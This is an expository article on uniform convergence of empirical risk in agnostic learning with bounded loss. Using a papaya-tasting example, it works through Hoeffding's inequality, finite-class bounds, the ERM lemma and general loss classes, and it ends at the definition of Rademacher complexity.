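# Uniform convergence of empirical risk in agnostic learning with bounded loss, and what it guarantees about generalisation

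## What problem does uniform convergence solve?

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule found in a limited amount of data will also work on new data. In this theory, a set of predictors has the uniform convergence property if, on a large enough random sample, every predictor in the set scores about the same as it would in the long run. For a single predictor, this follows from the law of large numbers. Learning requires it to hold for all the predictors at once, because the learner picks one after seeing the data.

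### The learning problem

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) introduce the subject with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The newcomer buys some papayas, records the colour and softness of each, and eats them. Each papaya gives an example z = (x, y), where x is its colour and softness, and the label y is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if not. The sample S is a list of n such examples.

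The theory assumes that some probability distribution D generates the examples independently, and that future papayas will come from the same D. The learner does not know D, which can have any shape. The independence assumption, however, does restrict where the theory applies. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give drug discovery as a case where it fails. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, and the compounds with known labels are not a random sample from any distribution.

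Before seeing any data the learner fixes a hypothesis class H, the set of candidate predictors. For papayas it might contain every rectangle in the plane of colour and softness, with the prediction "tasty" inside the rectangle and "not tasty" outside. A loss function ℓ(h, z) measures how badly hypothesis h does on example z. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one; someone predicting a baby's birth weight would more naturally use the squared difference between prediction and truth. Two averages of the loss matter:

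Population risk: L_D(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h, z) when z comes from D.

Empirical risk: L_S(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)].

Under the 0–1 loss, the population risk L_D(h) is the probability that the predictor h is wrong about the next papaya, and the empirical risk L_S(h) is the fraction of the papayas already eaten that it gets wrong. The learner wants a low population risk but can compute only the empirical risk. The difference L_D(h) − L_S(h) is the generalisation gap. A predictor with a small gap can still be bad. For example, one that is wrong on half the sample and on half the island's papayas has a gap of zero.

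The obvious way to learn is to output a hypothesis in H with the lowest empirical risk. This rule is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

The learner's goal depends on what we assume about the labels. In the realisable setting, some hypothesis in H has zero population risk (a rectangle sorts the island's papayas perfectly), and the learner must bring its risk below a chosen ε. The agnostic setting drops that assumption. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rule based on those two features is always right. The learner's excess risk, meaning its population risk minus the lowest population risk in H, must instead be at most ε. If the best rectangle is wrong on 20% of papayas, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 succeeds if it is wrong on at most 25%.

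### Why the law of large numbers is not enough

Take one hypothesis h and fix it before drawing the sample. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random numbers whose mean is L_D(h), so by the law of large numbers their average L_S(h) converges to L_D(h) as n grows. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the speed. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1,

P( |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

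With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is a little over 1.3%. So if an islander gives the newcomer a ready-made rule and the newcomer tries it on 1,000 papayas, the score is very likely to be within five percentage points of the rule's true score. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in the Caltech lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*, calls this "verification" of a hypothesis rather than learning, because nobody has yet chosen between hypotheses.

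The same lecture uses coin tosses to show the effect of choosing a hypothesis by its empirical risk. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads every time with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. With 1,000 fair coins tossed ten times each, the probability that at least one shows ten heads is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. If each coin represents a hypothesis and each head a correct prediction, every hypothesis has a population risk of 1/2. Yet the one with the best record will, more often than not, have an empirical risk of zero, and it will still be wrong half the time on new predictions. The law of large numbers still applies to any hypothesis chosen in advance, but the lowest of 1,000 noisy empirical risks is likely to be one that noise has pushed below the population risk.

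More data solves the problem for the coins. With thirty tosses each, the chance that any of the 1,000 shows only heads is below one in a million. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) recall in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* that the sample size needed to estimate the averages of M functions together grows only with the logarithm of M. Coins are in one respect a harder case than hypotheses, because their results are independent of one another. Two nearly identical rectangles get almost the same score on any sample, so there are fewer chances for a fluke than the number of rectangles would suggest.

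With an infinite class, more data may not help at all. Suppose that half of the island's papayas are tasty, and that colour and softness vary continuously, so that no two papayas match exactly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider a predictor that memorises the sample. It outputs the recorded label for any papaya that matches one in the sample, and "not tasty" for every other papaya. Its empirical risk is zero on every sample. A fresh papaya almost surely matches none in the sample, so the predictor labels it "not tasty" and has a population risk of 1/2. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, who build the same example on the interval from 0 to 1, point out that random guessing would do equally well. The gap between the two risks is 1/2 for any sample size. If the class contains such predictors, ERM can select one, because no hypothesis can have an empirical risk below zero.

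An ordinary hypothesis class can contain the memoriser. In an exercise, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David ask readers to write it as a polynomial thresholded at zero, so anyone who fits polynomials of unlimited degree already has it in the class. The law of large numbers holds for each memoriser chosen before the test sample is drawn. If one is built from last year's papayas and tested on this year's, its empirical risk will be near 1/2. The problem always comes from the memoriser built from the current sample, which is a different member of the class for each new sample.

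### One sample for all hypotheses, one sample size for all distributions

What the learner needs, then, is a sample on which no hypothesis in the class looks much better or worse than it is. A sample S is ε-representative if

|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H.

On such a sample, the empirical risk of any hypothesis the learner might choose is within ε of its true risk, however the learner chooses it. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) describes this with a borrowed slogan, "what you see is what you get".

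A class has the uniform convergence property if large samples are reliably of this kind. In full: there is a function n_UC(ε, δ) such that for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, for every distribution D, and for every n ≥ n_UC(ε, δ), a sample S of n independent examples from D satisfies

P( for every h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The sample complexity of uniform convergence is the smallest function that satisfies the definition. The guarantee must allow a failure probability δ because a random sample can be unrepresentative. On an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty, the newcomer may happen to eat only bad ones.

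The order of the quantifiers is the most important part of the definition, and the phrase "for every h in H" stands inside the probability. If it stood outside, the definition would require only that, for every h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this far weaker condition for any class when the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the same sample size, n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), is enough for every hypothesis. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain "uniform" as a fixed sample size that works for all members of H and all distributions. The explanation is correct, but a hasty reader could take it for the weaker condition, in which all hypotheses share a sample size but the samples whose empirical risk is far from the true risk may differ from one hypothesis to the next.

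Call a sample bad for a hypothesis if the hypothesis's empirical risk on it differs from its true risk by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality makes the set of bad samples improbable for each hypothesis. Uniform convergence requires the union of these sets to be improbable, but a union of infinitely many improbable sets can contain every sample. This happens with the memorisers. For any ε below 1/2, every sample is bad for the memoriser built from it, so the probability of drawing an ε-representative sample is zero at every n.

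The definition also fixes the sample size before the distribution D, so the same size must work for every D. A weaker definition would let the sample size depend on D. To see the difference, let the descriptions be whole numbers and let H contain every yes-or-no rule on the whole numbers. Under any single D, some finite set of numbers carries nearly all of the probability. As the sample grows, the observed frequency of each of those numbers with each label settles near its probability, so the empirical risks of all the rules settle near their population risks together. But the sample size this takes depends on D. Suppose D is spread evenly over the first million numbers, the correct label is always "yes", and we draw 1,000 examples. The rule that outputs "yes" only on the numbers in the sample has zero empirical risk and a population risk of at least 99.9%. For any fixed sample size, a distribution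 spread evenly over enough numbers produces a similar gap. H therefore lacks uniform convergence as defined above, although it satisfies the weaker definition.

The stricter order is the useful one for a learner who does not know D, because such a learner cannot calculate a sample size that depends on D. It gives a distribution-free guarantee, meaning that the required n depends only on the class, the loss, ε and δ, so the learner can in principle calculate it before collecting any data. However, this n must be large enough for the least favourable distribution, which may be very different from D.

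### From distribution functions to agnostic learning

The first theorem of this type is older than machine learning. The distribution function F(t) of a random number is the probability that the number is at most t, and its empirical counterpart is the fraction of the sample that is at most t. At any single t, the difference between the two tends to zero as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. In 1933 Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved that the largest difference over all t also tends to zero. If each threshold t is treated as a hypothesis, this is uniform convergence for the class of thresholds. Alon and colleagues stress that the theorem makes it possible to estimate an entire distribution function without assuming anything about its shape. Probabilists still call classes with the uniform convergence property Glivenko–Cantelli classes.

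Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the thresholds with an arbitrary family of events. They had drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968 and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). There they start from Bernoulli's theorem for one event and ask when the frequencies of a whole class of events, all measured on the same sample, approach their probabilities together. They warn that this can fail "even in the simplest of examples". They then give a sufficient condition that does not involve the distribution and a necessary and sufficient condition that does, and derive Glivenko's theorem as an example. The sufficient condition led to the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which a class of yes-or-no functions produces every possible labelling.

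Vapnik and Chervonenkis had learning machines in mind from the start. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) points out that they called a uniform law of large numbers "necessary in the construction of learning algorithms" in the introduction to their 1968 note. This turned out to be true for binary classification, but not for learning problems in general.

Computer scientists came to the subject through a different question. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked which concepts a machine could learn without explicit programming in a polynomial number of steps. In Valiant's model, the learner must output a hypothesis with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This requirement gives the model its name, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which Sterkenburg traces to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. The original model was realisable, meaning that a true concept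 from a known class produced the labels.

David Haussler dropped that assumption in the early 1990s and also allowed general losses. Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie dropped it too in *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (1992). Its abstract explains that the learning is called agnostic because the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. Accurate empirical risks matter more in this setting. In the realisable setting, a learner can discard every hypothesis that makes a mistake on the sample, and the only danger is a bad hypothesis that happens to make none. In the agnostic setting, every hypothesis may make mistakes, so the learner has to decide whether a hypothesis with an empirical risk of 21% really has a lower true risk than one with 23%.

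## Why does a representative sample make it safe to minimise training error?

Suppose the newcomer's sample is ε/2-representative, meaning that every rectangle's empirical risk is within ε/2 of its population risk. Then the rectangle with the fewest mistakes on the sample has a population risk within ε of the lowest for any rectangle. The proof of this lemma takes three inequalities and works for any class and any loss.

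### The lemma

Let ĥ be a hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk in H, and let h* be one with the lowest population risk. The learner can find ĥ from the sample but does not know h*. Simovici, in *Learning via Uniform Convergence*, attaches a reason to each step:

L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2, because ĥ is in H and the sample is ε/2-representative.

L_S(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h*), because nothing in H has a lower empirical risk than ĥ.

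L_S(h*) ≤ L_D(h*) + ε/2, because h* is in H and the sample is ε/2-representative.

Together they give L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_D(h*) + ε.

Take the island where the best rectangle is wrong on 20% of papayas, with ε = 0.05. On a 0.025-representative sample, that rectangle is wrong on at most 22.5% of the sample. The rectangle that ERM picks does at least as well on the sample, so it is also wrong on at most 22.5% of the sample, and therefore on at most 25% of the island's papayas.

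The tolerance is ε/2 because the training errors of two rectangles can be off in opposite directions. The best rectangle, with a true error of 20%, may have a training error 2.5 points too high, while a rectangle with a true error of 25% has one 2.5 points too low. Both then have a training error of 22.5%, and ERM may choose either. The ε in the lemma therefore cannot be any smaller without further assumptions.

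This proof uses no probability. Chance affects only whether the sample is representative, which the learner cannot check without knowing the population risks. Uniform convergence makes a representative sample likely, so ERM is a successful agnostic learner with n_UC(ε/2, δ) examples.

### When there is no exact minimiser

We assumed in the proof that ĥ and h* exist. Under the 0–1 loss, ĥ always exists, because an empirical risk can take only the values 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, so some hypothesis must have the lowest value that occurs. But h* may not exist. Suppose each hypothesis answers "yes" to all numbers below some cut-off and "no" to the rest, the correct answer is always "yes", and D gives positive probability to the numbers above every cut-off. Raising the cut-off brings the population risk arbitrarily close to zero, but no hypothesis reaches zero.

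ĥ can also fail to exist with other losses. Suppose the hypotheses are constant guesses strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and every label in the sample is 1. Moving any guess closer to 1 lowers the training error, so no guess minimises it. Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, point out that the learner may then have to settle for an almost-minimiser.

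The lemma survives with a small change. Write inf for the greatest lower bound of a set of risks, whether or not any hypothesis attains it. Let ĥ be any hypothesis whose empirical risk is within η of inf L_S, and for some small τ > 0 pick a hypothesis h_τ whose population risk is within τ of inf L_D. The same steps give

Suppose the sample S is ε/2-representative, meaning that the training error L_S(h) is within ε/2 of the true error L_D(h) for every hypothesis h in the class. Let ĥ have training error within η of the lowest in the class, and let h_τ have true error within τ > 0 of the lowest in the class, inf L_D. Then L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h_τ) + η + ε/2 ≤ L_D(h_τ) + η + ε ≤ inf L_D + τ + η + ε. The first and third inequalities hold because S is representative, the second because ĥ nearly minimises training error, and the fourth by the choice of h_τ. Since τ can be arbitrarily small,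 the true error of ĥ is at most inf L_D + η + ε.

Only the proof uses τ, and the learner's output does not depend on it, so we can let τ shrink to zero, and the excess risk is at most ε + η. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) allow for this slack in their definitions by measuring risk against the infimum and studying "asymptotic" empirical risk minimisers, for which the expected value of η tends to zero as the sample grows. The same η covers the more ordinary case where a minimiser exists but the computer stops before finding it.

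### Two guarantees

If the sample is representative, the generalisation gap is at most ε/2 for any output in H, however the learner arrived at it. A representative sample also guarantees low excess risk, but only if the output's training loss is close to the lowest possible.

Suppose a training program gets stuck at a rectangle that is wrong on 30% of a 0.025-representative sample. The newcomer still knows that its error rate on the island is at most 32.5%, but not whether another rectangle would have achieved 20%. Sharan (2023) draws two curves of training loss in *Lecture 2* of a course on machine learning theory, one with a single valley and one with several. Uniform convergence can hold for both, but on the second curve, a method that repeatedly moves downhill may stop in a valley that isn't the lowest.

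For models that are hard to train, a bound on the gap between training error and true error is often the only guarantee available. *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that switch between several modes of behaviour, where the switches are not observed. Fitting a model to such a system means minimising a loss with many local minima, usually with a heuristic, and in most cases nobody can characterise in advance the model it will return. A bound that holds for every model in the class applies to whichever one the heuristic returns.

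The condition that the output stays in H is easy to break by accident. If the newcomer looks at the data, finds that every rectangle fits poorly and tries circles instead, the guarantee for rectangles does not cover the circle. For the guarantee to hold, H has to contain every shape the newcomer would have been willing to try.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, connect the two guarantees by an identity. For any output ĥ,

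excess risk = [L_D(ĥ) − L_S(ĥ)] + [L_S(ĥ) − inf L_S] + [inf L_S − inf L_D].

The first bracket is the gap, and the second is the optimisation error, the η of the previous argument. They describe the third as generally non-positive and conclude that bounding the first two is enough. This holds on average because the expected value of the lowest score in the class cannot exceed the expected score of any one hypothesis. On a particular sample, though, the third bracket can be positive, because the best hypothesis may have a higher score on that sample than its expected score. On an ε/2-representative sample, the third bracket is at most ε/2.

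On an ε/2-representative sample, the lowest training loss in H is within ε/2 of the lowest population risk, so a learner that minimises the training loss also finds out roughly how good the class is. If the lowest training loss is 22% on a 0.025-representative sample, the lowest population risk in H is between 19.5% and 24.5%. If that is disappointing, the newcomer needs a better class or better measurements, since more papayas would not help much. The learner stuck at 30% can't conclude this, because it hasn't found the lowest training loss.

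Neither guarantee implies the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reserve the word "generalizes" for a rule whose gap tends to zero and "consistent" for one whose excess risk does, and they warn that other writers combine the two. A bad predictor can have a gap of zero, as we have seen. A predictor can also have a large gap but no excess risk. If a coin toss decided the taste of each papaya on an island, every predictor would have a population risk of 1/2, so the memoriser would have no excess risk, but its gap would be 1/2.

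### What the proof leaves unused

Two-sided closeness for every hypothesis is more than the lemma needs. When ĥ minimises the empirical risk, the second bracket of the identity is zero, and comparing ĥ directly with h* gives what van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, calls the basic inequality:

L_D(ĥ) − L_D(h*) ≤ [L_D(ĥ) − L_S(ĥ)] + [L_S(h*) − L_D(h*)].

Sharan calls the first of these brackets "trickier" and the second "easy to bound". The second is easy because h* does not depend on the sample, so it can be treated as fixed in advance even though the learner does not know it. The first contains ĥ, which the learner chooses using the sample, so the usual remedy is to bound L_D(h) − L_S(h) for every h at once.

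So the proof requires that no hypothesis's training error is much below its true error, and that one good comparator's training error is not much above its true error. Any other hypothesis can have a training error far above its true error. If a rectangle with a true error of 40% has a training error of 60%, ERM correctly rejects it. Villa and colleagues call classes that meet the first requirement on large samples "one-sided Glivenko–Cantelli". For a bounded loss, any class that meets this requirement in the distribution-free sense also has the two-sided property.

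Van der Laan calls the step from ĥ to the whole class simple but loose. It accounts for the largest fluctuation anywhere in H, including among hypotheses far from h* that a learner with plenty of data would rarely choose.

### Finite classes

It remains to show that some classes do have uniform convergence. For finite ones, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound are enough.

Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality in 1963. To prove it for a fixed hypothesis h, let X₁, …, Xₙ be its losses on the sample, each between 0 and 1 with mean μ = L_D(h). For any λ > 0, the average loss exceeds μ by at least ε exactly when exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random number reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Because the examples are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of n factors, and each factor is at most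 exp(λ²/8) because the loss stays within an interval of length 1. Hence

P( L_S(h) − L_D(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnε).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument bounds the probability of an equally large error in the other direction. Adding the two bounds gives the factor 2 in the version for absolute differences. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* lists both versions. According to Bentkus's *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's bounds until Michel Talagrand inserted certain missing factors in 1995.

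The union bound is a simpler fact. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Apply it to the events that the sample is bad for h, one for each h in H:

P( for some h in H, |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

The argument holds for any distribution D, however the labels arise, so every finite class has uniform convergence when the loss lies in [0, 1]. By the lemma, ERM then has excess risk at most ε once n ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². This is four times as many examples as uniform convergence to within ε requires, because the lemma needs uniform convergence to within ε/2.

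With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the formula requires 2,442 examples to keep every gap within 0.05, and 9,765 to keep the excess risk within 0.05. A single hypothesis fixed in advance needs 1,060 examples for a gap of 0.05, so choosing among 1,000 hypotheses takes a little over twice as much data as checking one. Choosing among a million takes only 3,823 examples for the same gap.

A larger class requires so few extra examples because Hoeffding's bound falls exponentially with n. Sharan compares it with Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance. A loss between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of a bad sample for one hypothesis by 1/(4nε²). With this bound summed over 1,000 hypotheses, the same guarantee requires ten million examples, and doubling the number of hypotheses would double that number.

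The figure of 9,765 also shows how much the unused half of the lemma costs. ERM can fail here only if one of the other 999 hypotheses looks too good or the best one looks too bad. Counting just these 1,000 events reduces the requirement to 9,211. A larger saving comes from dividing the tolerance of 0.05 unequally. One fixed comparator is easier to control than 999 possible impostors, so we can hold it to about 0.020 and allow the others about 0.030. Splitting δ equally between the two risks then brings the requirement down to roughly 6,700. (The failure probability can also be shared out unequally within the class, with a larger share for hypotheses the learner favours beforehand.)

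### Classes stored on a computer

A rectangle has four edges, and each can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, so the class of rectangles is infinite and the union bound does not apply. A computer, however, stores each edge in a fixed number of bits. With p parameters of b bits each, there are at most 2^(bp) different hypotheses, and ln|H| is at most bp·ln 2. For a loss in [0, 1], the finite-class theorem then requires

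n ≥ (bp·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

Metakalard and colleagues apply this argument to models on devices such as microcontrollers, using the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. Their stated bound for independent data has n where their proof yields 2n, so it is larger than necessary by a factor of √2. They recommend the argument for its simplicity, since a user needs to know only how many bits the model occupies.

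*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, interprets ln|H| as the length of the description needed to identify which member of the class the learner selected. At ε = 0.05, each bit of that description adds about 139 examples to the required sample. A rectangle with four edges stored at 64 bits each takes 256 bits to describe, so with δ = 0.01 the newcomer needs 36,549 papayas to keep every rectangle's gap within 0.05.

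The result is valid but can be very loose. The required number of examples drops to 18,805 with 32 bits per edge and to 9,932 with 16 bits, although the extra digits barely move the edges and change almost no predictions. Sharan objects that the count includes every stored function, even when many of them predict alike. If all 1,000 hypotheses in a class always made the same predictions, 1,060 examples would be enough for a gap of 0.05, but the theorem would still require 2,442. Sharan recommends the method for rough calculations and uses VC dimension for a fuller answer.

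The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful for large models. A neural network with a million parameters of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to describe. The theorem would require some 4.4 billion examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. With fewer than about 11 million examples, its bound on the gap exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also judge the requirement too strict for current networks.

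Rounding also changes the hypothesis class. The excess-risk guarantee compares the learner with the best hypothesis the computer can store, and coarse rounding may have removed the ones that predict well. Metakalard and colleagues therefore suggest using the bound to choose b, by weighing the extra data that more bits require against the accuracy lost with fewer bits. Crude counting does not always explain the growth with b. *Why ReLU?* (2026) constructs a class and a distribution for which a constant number of examples is enough with exact real numbers, but after rounding to q bits the number needed grows at least in proportion to q.

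## What changes when labels are arbitrary and the loss is general?

The guarantee for finite classes already covers arbitrary labels, because D is a distribution over labelled examples z = (x, y). But such labels affect how low a risk the learner can achieve and how much data it needs. A general loss can also turn a simple class of predictors into a complicated class of losses.

### Competing with the best rule in the class

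Valiant's model has a distribution over descriptions x and a labelling function from a known class. David Haussler's agnostic model replaces both with one distribution over pairs (x, y). The same x can appear with different labels, so the pairs the learner receives "need not even describe a partial function" (Coregliano and Malliaris, 2024, *High-arity PAC learning via exchangeability*).

A pair of contradictory examples does not affect how ERM ranks the rules. When two papayas look the same and only one is tasty, every rule is wrong about exactly one of them. *Toward efficient agnostic learning* uses this fact to delete such pairs from a sample.

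The learner's benchmark is the best hypothesis in the class, even if that hypothesis makes mistakes. The best rectangle might often be wrong because taste is partly random or because the tasty papayas form a ring that no rectangle fits, and the learner does not need to find out which.

Kearns, Schapire and Sellie also separate the benchmark, which they call the "touchstone" class, from the class the learner chooses from. They usually make the second class larger, because this can make the computation easier. The learner then needs a sample that is representative for the larger class.

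### Why 1/ε becomes 1/ε²

In the realisable setting, ERM can fail only if some hypothesis with a population risk above ε makes no mistakes on the sample. One such hypothesis survives n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). By the union bound,

P( some h in H has L_D(h) > ε and L_S(h) = 0 ) ≤ |H|·exp(−εn).

This is at most δ once n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With 1,000 hypotheses, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the learner needs 231 examples, compared with 9,765 under the agnostic theorem. At ε = 0.01 the figures are 1,152 and 244,122, because dividing ε by five multiplies the realisable requirement by five and the agnostic one by twenty-five.

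The realisable argument does not apply when every hypothesis makes mistakes. A rectangle that mislabels 20% of papayas has less than a one in 10²² chance of labelling all 231 papayas in a sample correctly, so the learner has to compare error rates above zero.

Such rates are harder to estimate. If a hypothesis has population risk p under the 0–1 loss, its empirical risk has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p near ε, this is about √(ε/n), which drops below ε once n exceeds 1/ε. For p = 20% it is 0.4/√n, which drops below ε only once n exceeds 0.16/ε². (When the best risk in the class is small but not zero, the cost lies between these extremes.)

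Even a cleverer learner can't avoid the factor 1/ε², as the example of a biased coin shows. Suppose all papayas look alike, so that tasting one is like tossing a biased coin, and suppose H contains two hypotheses, "always tasty" and "never tasty". On one island, slightly more than 52.5% of papayas are tasty, and on another, slightly less than 47.5% are. The wrong hypothesis has an excess risk just above 0.05 on either island, so a learner with ε = 0.05 must work out which island it is on.

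If all papayas on an island tasted the same, one would be enough to tell the islands apart. When each island has both kinds, the expected number of tasty papayas in a sample of n differs between the islands by about εn, and the standard deviation on either island is about √n/2. A learner can tell the islands apart reliably only when εn is several times √n/2, so n must be at least a constant multiple of 1/ε². By symmetry, no procedure has a better worst case than going with the majority in the sample, which needs about 2,160 papayas to be right 99% of the time. Halving ε raises this to about 8,650.

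The difficulty in this argument comes from the mismatch between the labels and the class, and it remains even if nature is not random. *Toward efficient agnostic learning* uses "agnostic PAC model" for a narrower setting in which a fixed but arbitrary function determines every label. Suppose that papayas do differ in appearance and that a very irregular function of appearance makes 52.5% of them tasty. To a learner choosing between the two constant answers, the labels then look just like coin tosses.

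The example extends to larger classes if there are d different descriptions, each with its own slightly biased coin, and H contains every way of labelling them. The learner then has only about n/d tosses to judge each coin. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, computed the lowest expected excess risk that any learner can guarantee in the worst case for VC dimension d. For large samples it is a constant divided by √(n/d), so an excess risk of ε requires a number of examples proportional to d/ε². The optimal learners are "voting" procedures, like the majority rule for a single coin. ERM does worse only because of tied votes, and the difference is negligible in large samples.

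### Losses that need no prediction

*On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) takes its general setting from Vapnik. A learning problem in this setting consists of a set of hypotheses, a set of possible examples, and a loss ℓ(h, z) for each hypothesis h and example z. This definition does not require examples to have labels or hypotheses to make predictions.

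| Problem | Hypothesis h | Example z | Loss ℓ(h, z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | a rule that assigns labels | (x, y) | 1 if h(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0 |
| Regression | a function with values in [0, 1] | (x, y), with y in [0, 1] | (h(x) − y)² |
| Clustering | k points c₁, …, c_k | a point x | squared distance from x to the nearest c_j |
| Classification with a complexity penalty | a rule that assigns labels | (x, y) | the 0–1 loss plus r(h) |

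Choosing where to place three fruit stalls on the island is a clustering problem. The examples are the homes of randomly chosen customers, and the loss is the squared distance from a home to the nearest stall. The loss is bounded because the island has a finite size.

The choice of loss also determines which hypothesis is best. Suppose papayas with a certain appearance are tasty 70% of the time. Under the 0–1 loss, the best prediction for them is "tasty", with an expected loss of 0.3. Under the squared loss, a hypothesis can predict a number, and the best number is the probability that the papaya is tasty, 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.21.

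The penalty r(h) in the last row depends on the hypothesis alone. With a penalty of 0.01 per degree, a polynomial rule of degree 7 with an error rate of 20% scores 0.27, the same as a straight line with an error rate of 26%. Two hypotheses can then agree on an example and still pay different losses for it. Coregliano and Malliaris use the term "agnostic loss function" for a loss that may depend on the hypothesis in this way. They call such a loss "local" if the dependence goes no further than a penalty, so that

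ℓ(h, z) = ℓ_r(x, h(x), y) + r(h),

where ℓ_r is an ordinary loss that compares a prediction with a label.

A penalty of this form does not affect uniform convergence. It adds the same r(h) to the empirical and the population risk of h, so it cancels in the generalisation gap, and the same samples remain representative. But ERM is now judged against the lowest sum of error and penalty in the class, so the hypothesis it returns may have an error rate well above the lowest in the class.

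Some measures of performance don't fit the form ℓ(h, z). The false positive rate of a rule is the share of bad papayas that it calls tasty. How much one mistake adds to this rate depends on how many bad papayas there are, so the rate is not an average of separate losses. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, call such measures non-decomposable. They give calibration as another example, which requires, for example, that it rain on 80% of the days when a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain.

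The central lemma would still work for these measures, since it requires only that the empirical and population values be close. But Hoeffding's inequality, in the form used so far, no longer shows that they are. No distribution-free sample size exists for the false positive rate. If one papaya in a million is bad, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no bad ones, leaving the learner no data from which to estimate the rate. Rothblum and Yona therefore have to make uniform convergence a separate condition on the loss. They classify calibration as meeting their conditions, but not weighted sums of the false positive and false negative rates.

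General losses also weaken the connection between realisable and agnostic learning. Under the 0–1 loss, learning with arbitrary labels takes more examples, but David and colleagues show that every class learnable in the realisable setting is also learnable in the agnostic one, even with infinitely many labels. One step of their proof takes the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample and removes the examples it gets wrong. A method for realisable samples can then fit the remaining examples perfectly. Its output has an empirical risk no higher than the best hypothesis's, because it is right wherever that hypothesis was right, and that hypothesis already had the maximum loss of 1 on each removed example.

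This step can fail when the loss takes an intermediate value, because the best hypothesis may have loss 1/2 on a removed example where the new output has loss 1. David and colleagues construct a problem that is learnable in the realisable setting but not in the agnostic one, even though its loss takes only three values.

### From the hypothesis class to the loss class

Each hypothesis h determines a function z ↦ ℓ(h, z), which gives the loss of h on each example z. The set of these functions is the loss class. L_S(h) is the average of this function over the sample, and L_D(h) is its expected value. Uniform convergence is therefore a property of the loss class, because it requires the average of every function in the class to be close to its expected value on a large sample.

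With this definition, the central lemma applies unchanged to fruit stalls as well as rectangles. But we usually know more about the hypotheses than about their losses, so we need a way to show that the loss class is simple when the hypothesis class is.

For the 0–1 loss with two labels, the two classes have the same VC dimension. Write the labels as 0 and 1.

Suppose first that H produces every labelling of the points x₁, …, x_m. If we give each point the label 0, the loss of h on (xᵢ, 0) is h(xᵢ), so the loss class produces every pattern of zeros and ones on these m examples.

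Conversely, suppose the loss class produces every pattern of losses on (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m). The points xᵢ must all be different, because no hypothesis is right about both (x, 0) and (x, 1). For any labelling b₁, …, b_m, some h in H has loss 0 wherever bᵢ = yᵢ and loss 1 everywhere else. Since there are only two labels, h must predict b₁, …, b_m.

So with two labels, letting them be arbitrary leaves the VC dimension unchanged. The last step of the proof fails with three or more labels, because a loss of 1 no longer determines which wrong label h chose. The VC dimension of the loss class is then called the graph dimension, and David and colleagues show that it governs the rate of uniform convergence for any number of labels.

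For real-valued predictions the usual tool is Rademacher complexity. Attach an independent random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, to each example in the sample, and define

R_S(F) = the expected value, over the signs, of sup_{f in F} (1/n)·[σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)].

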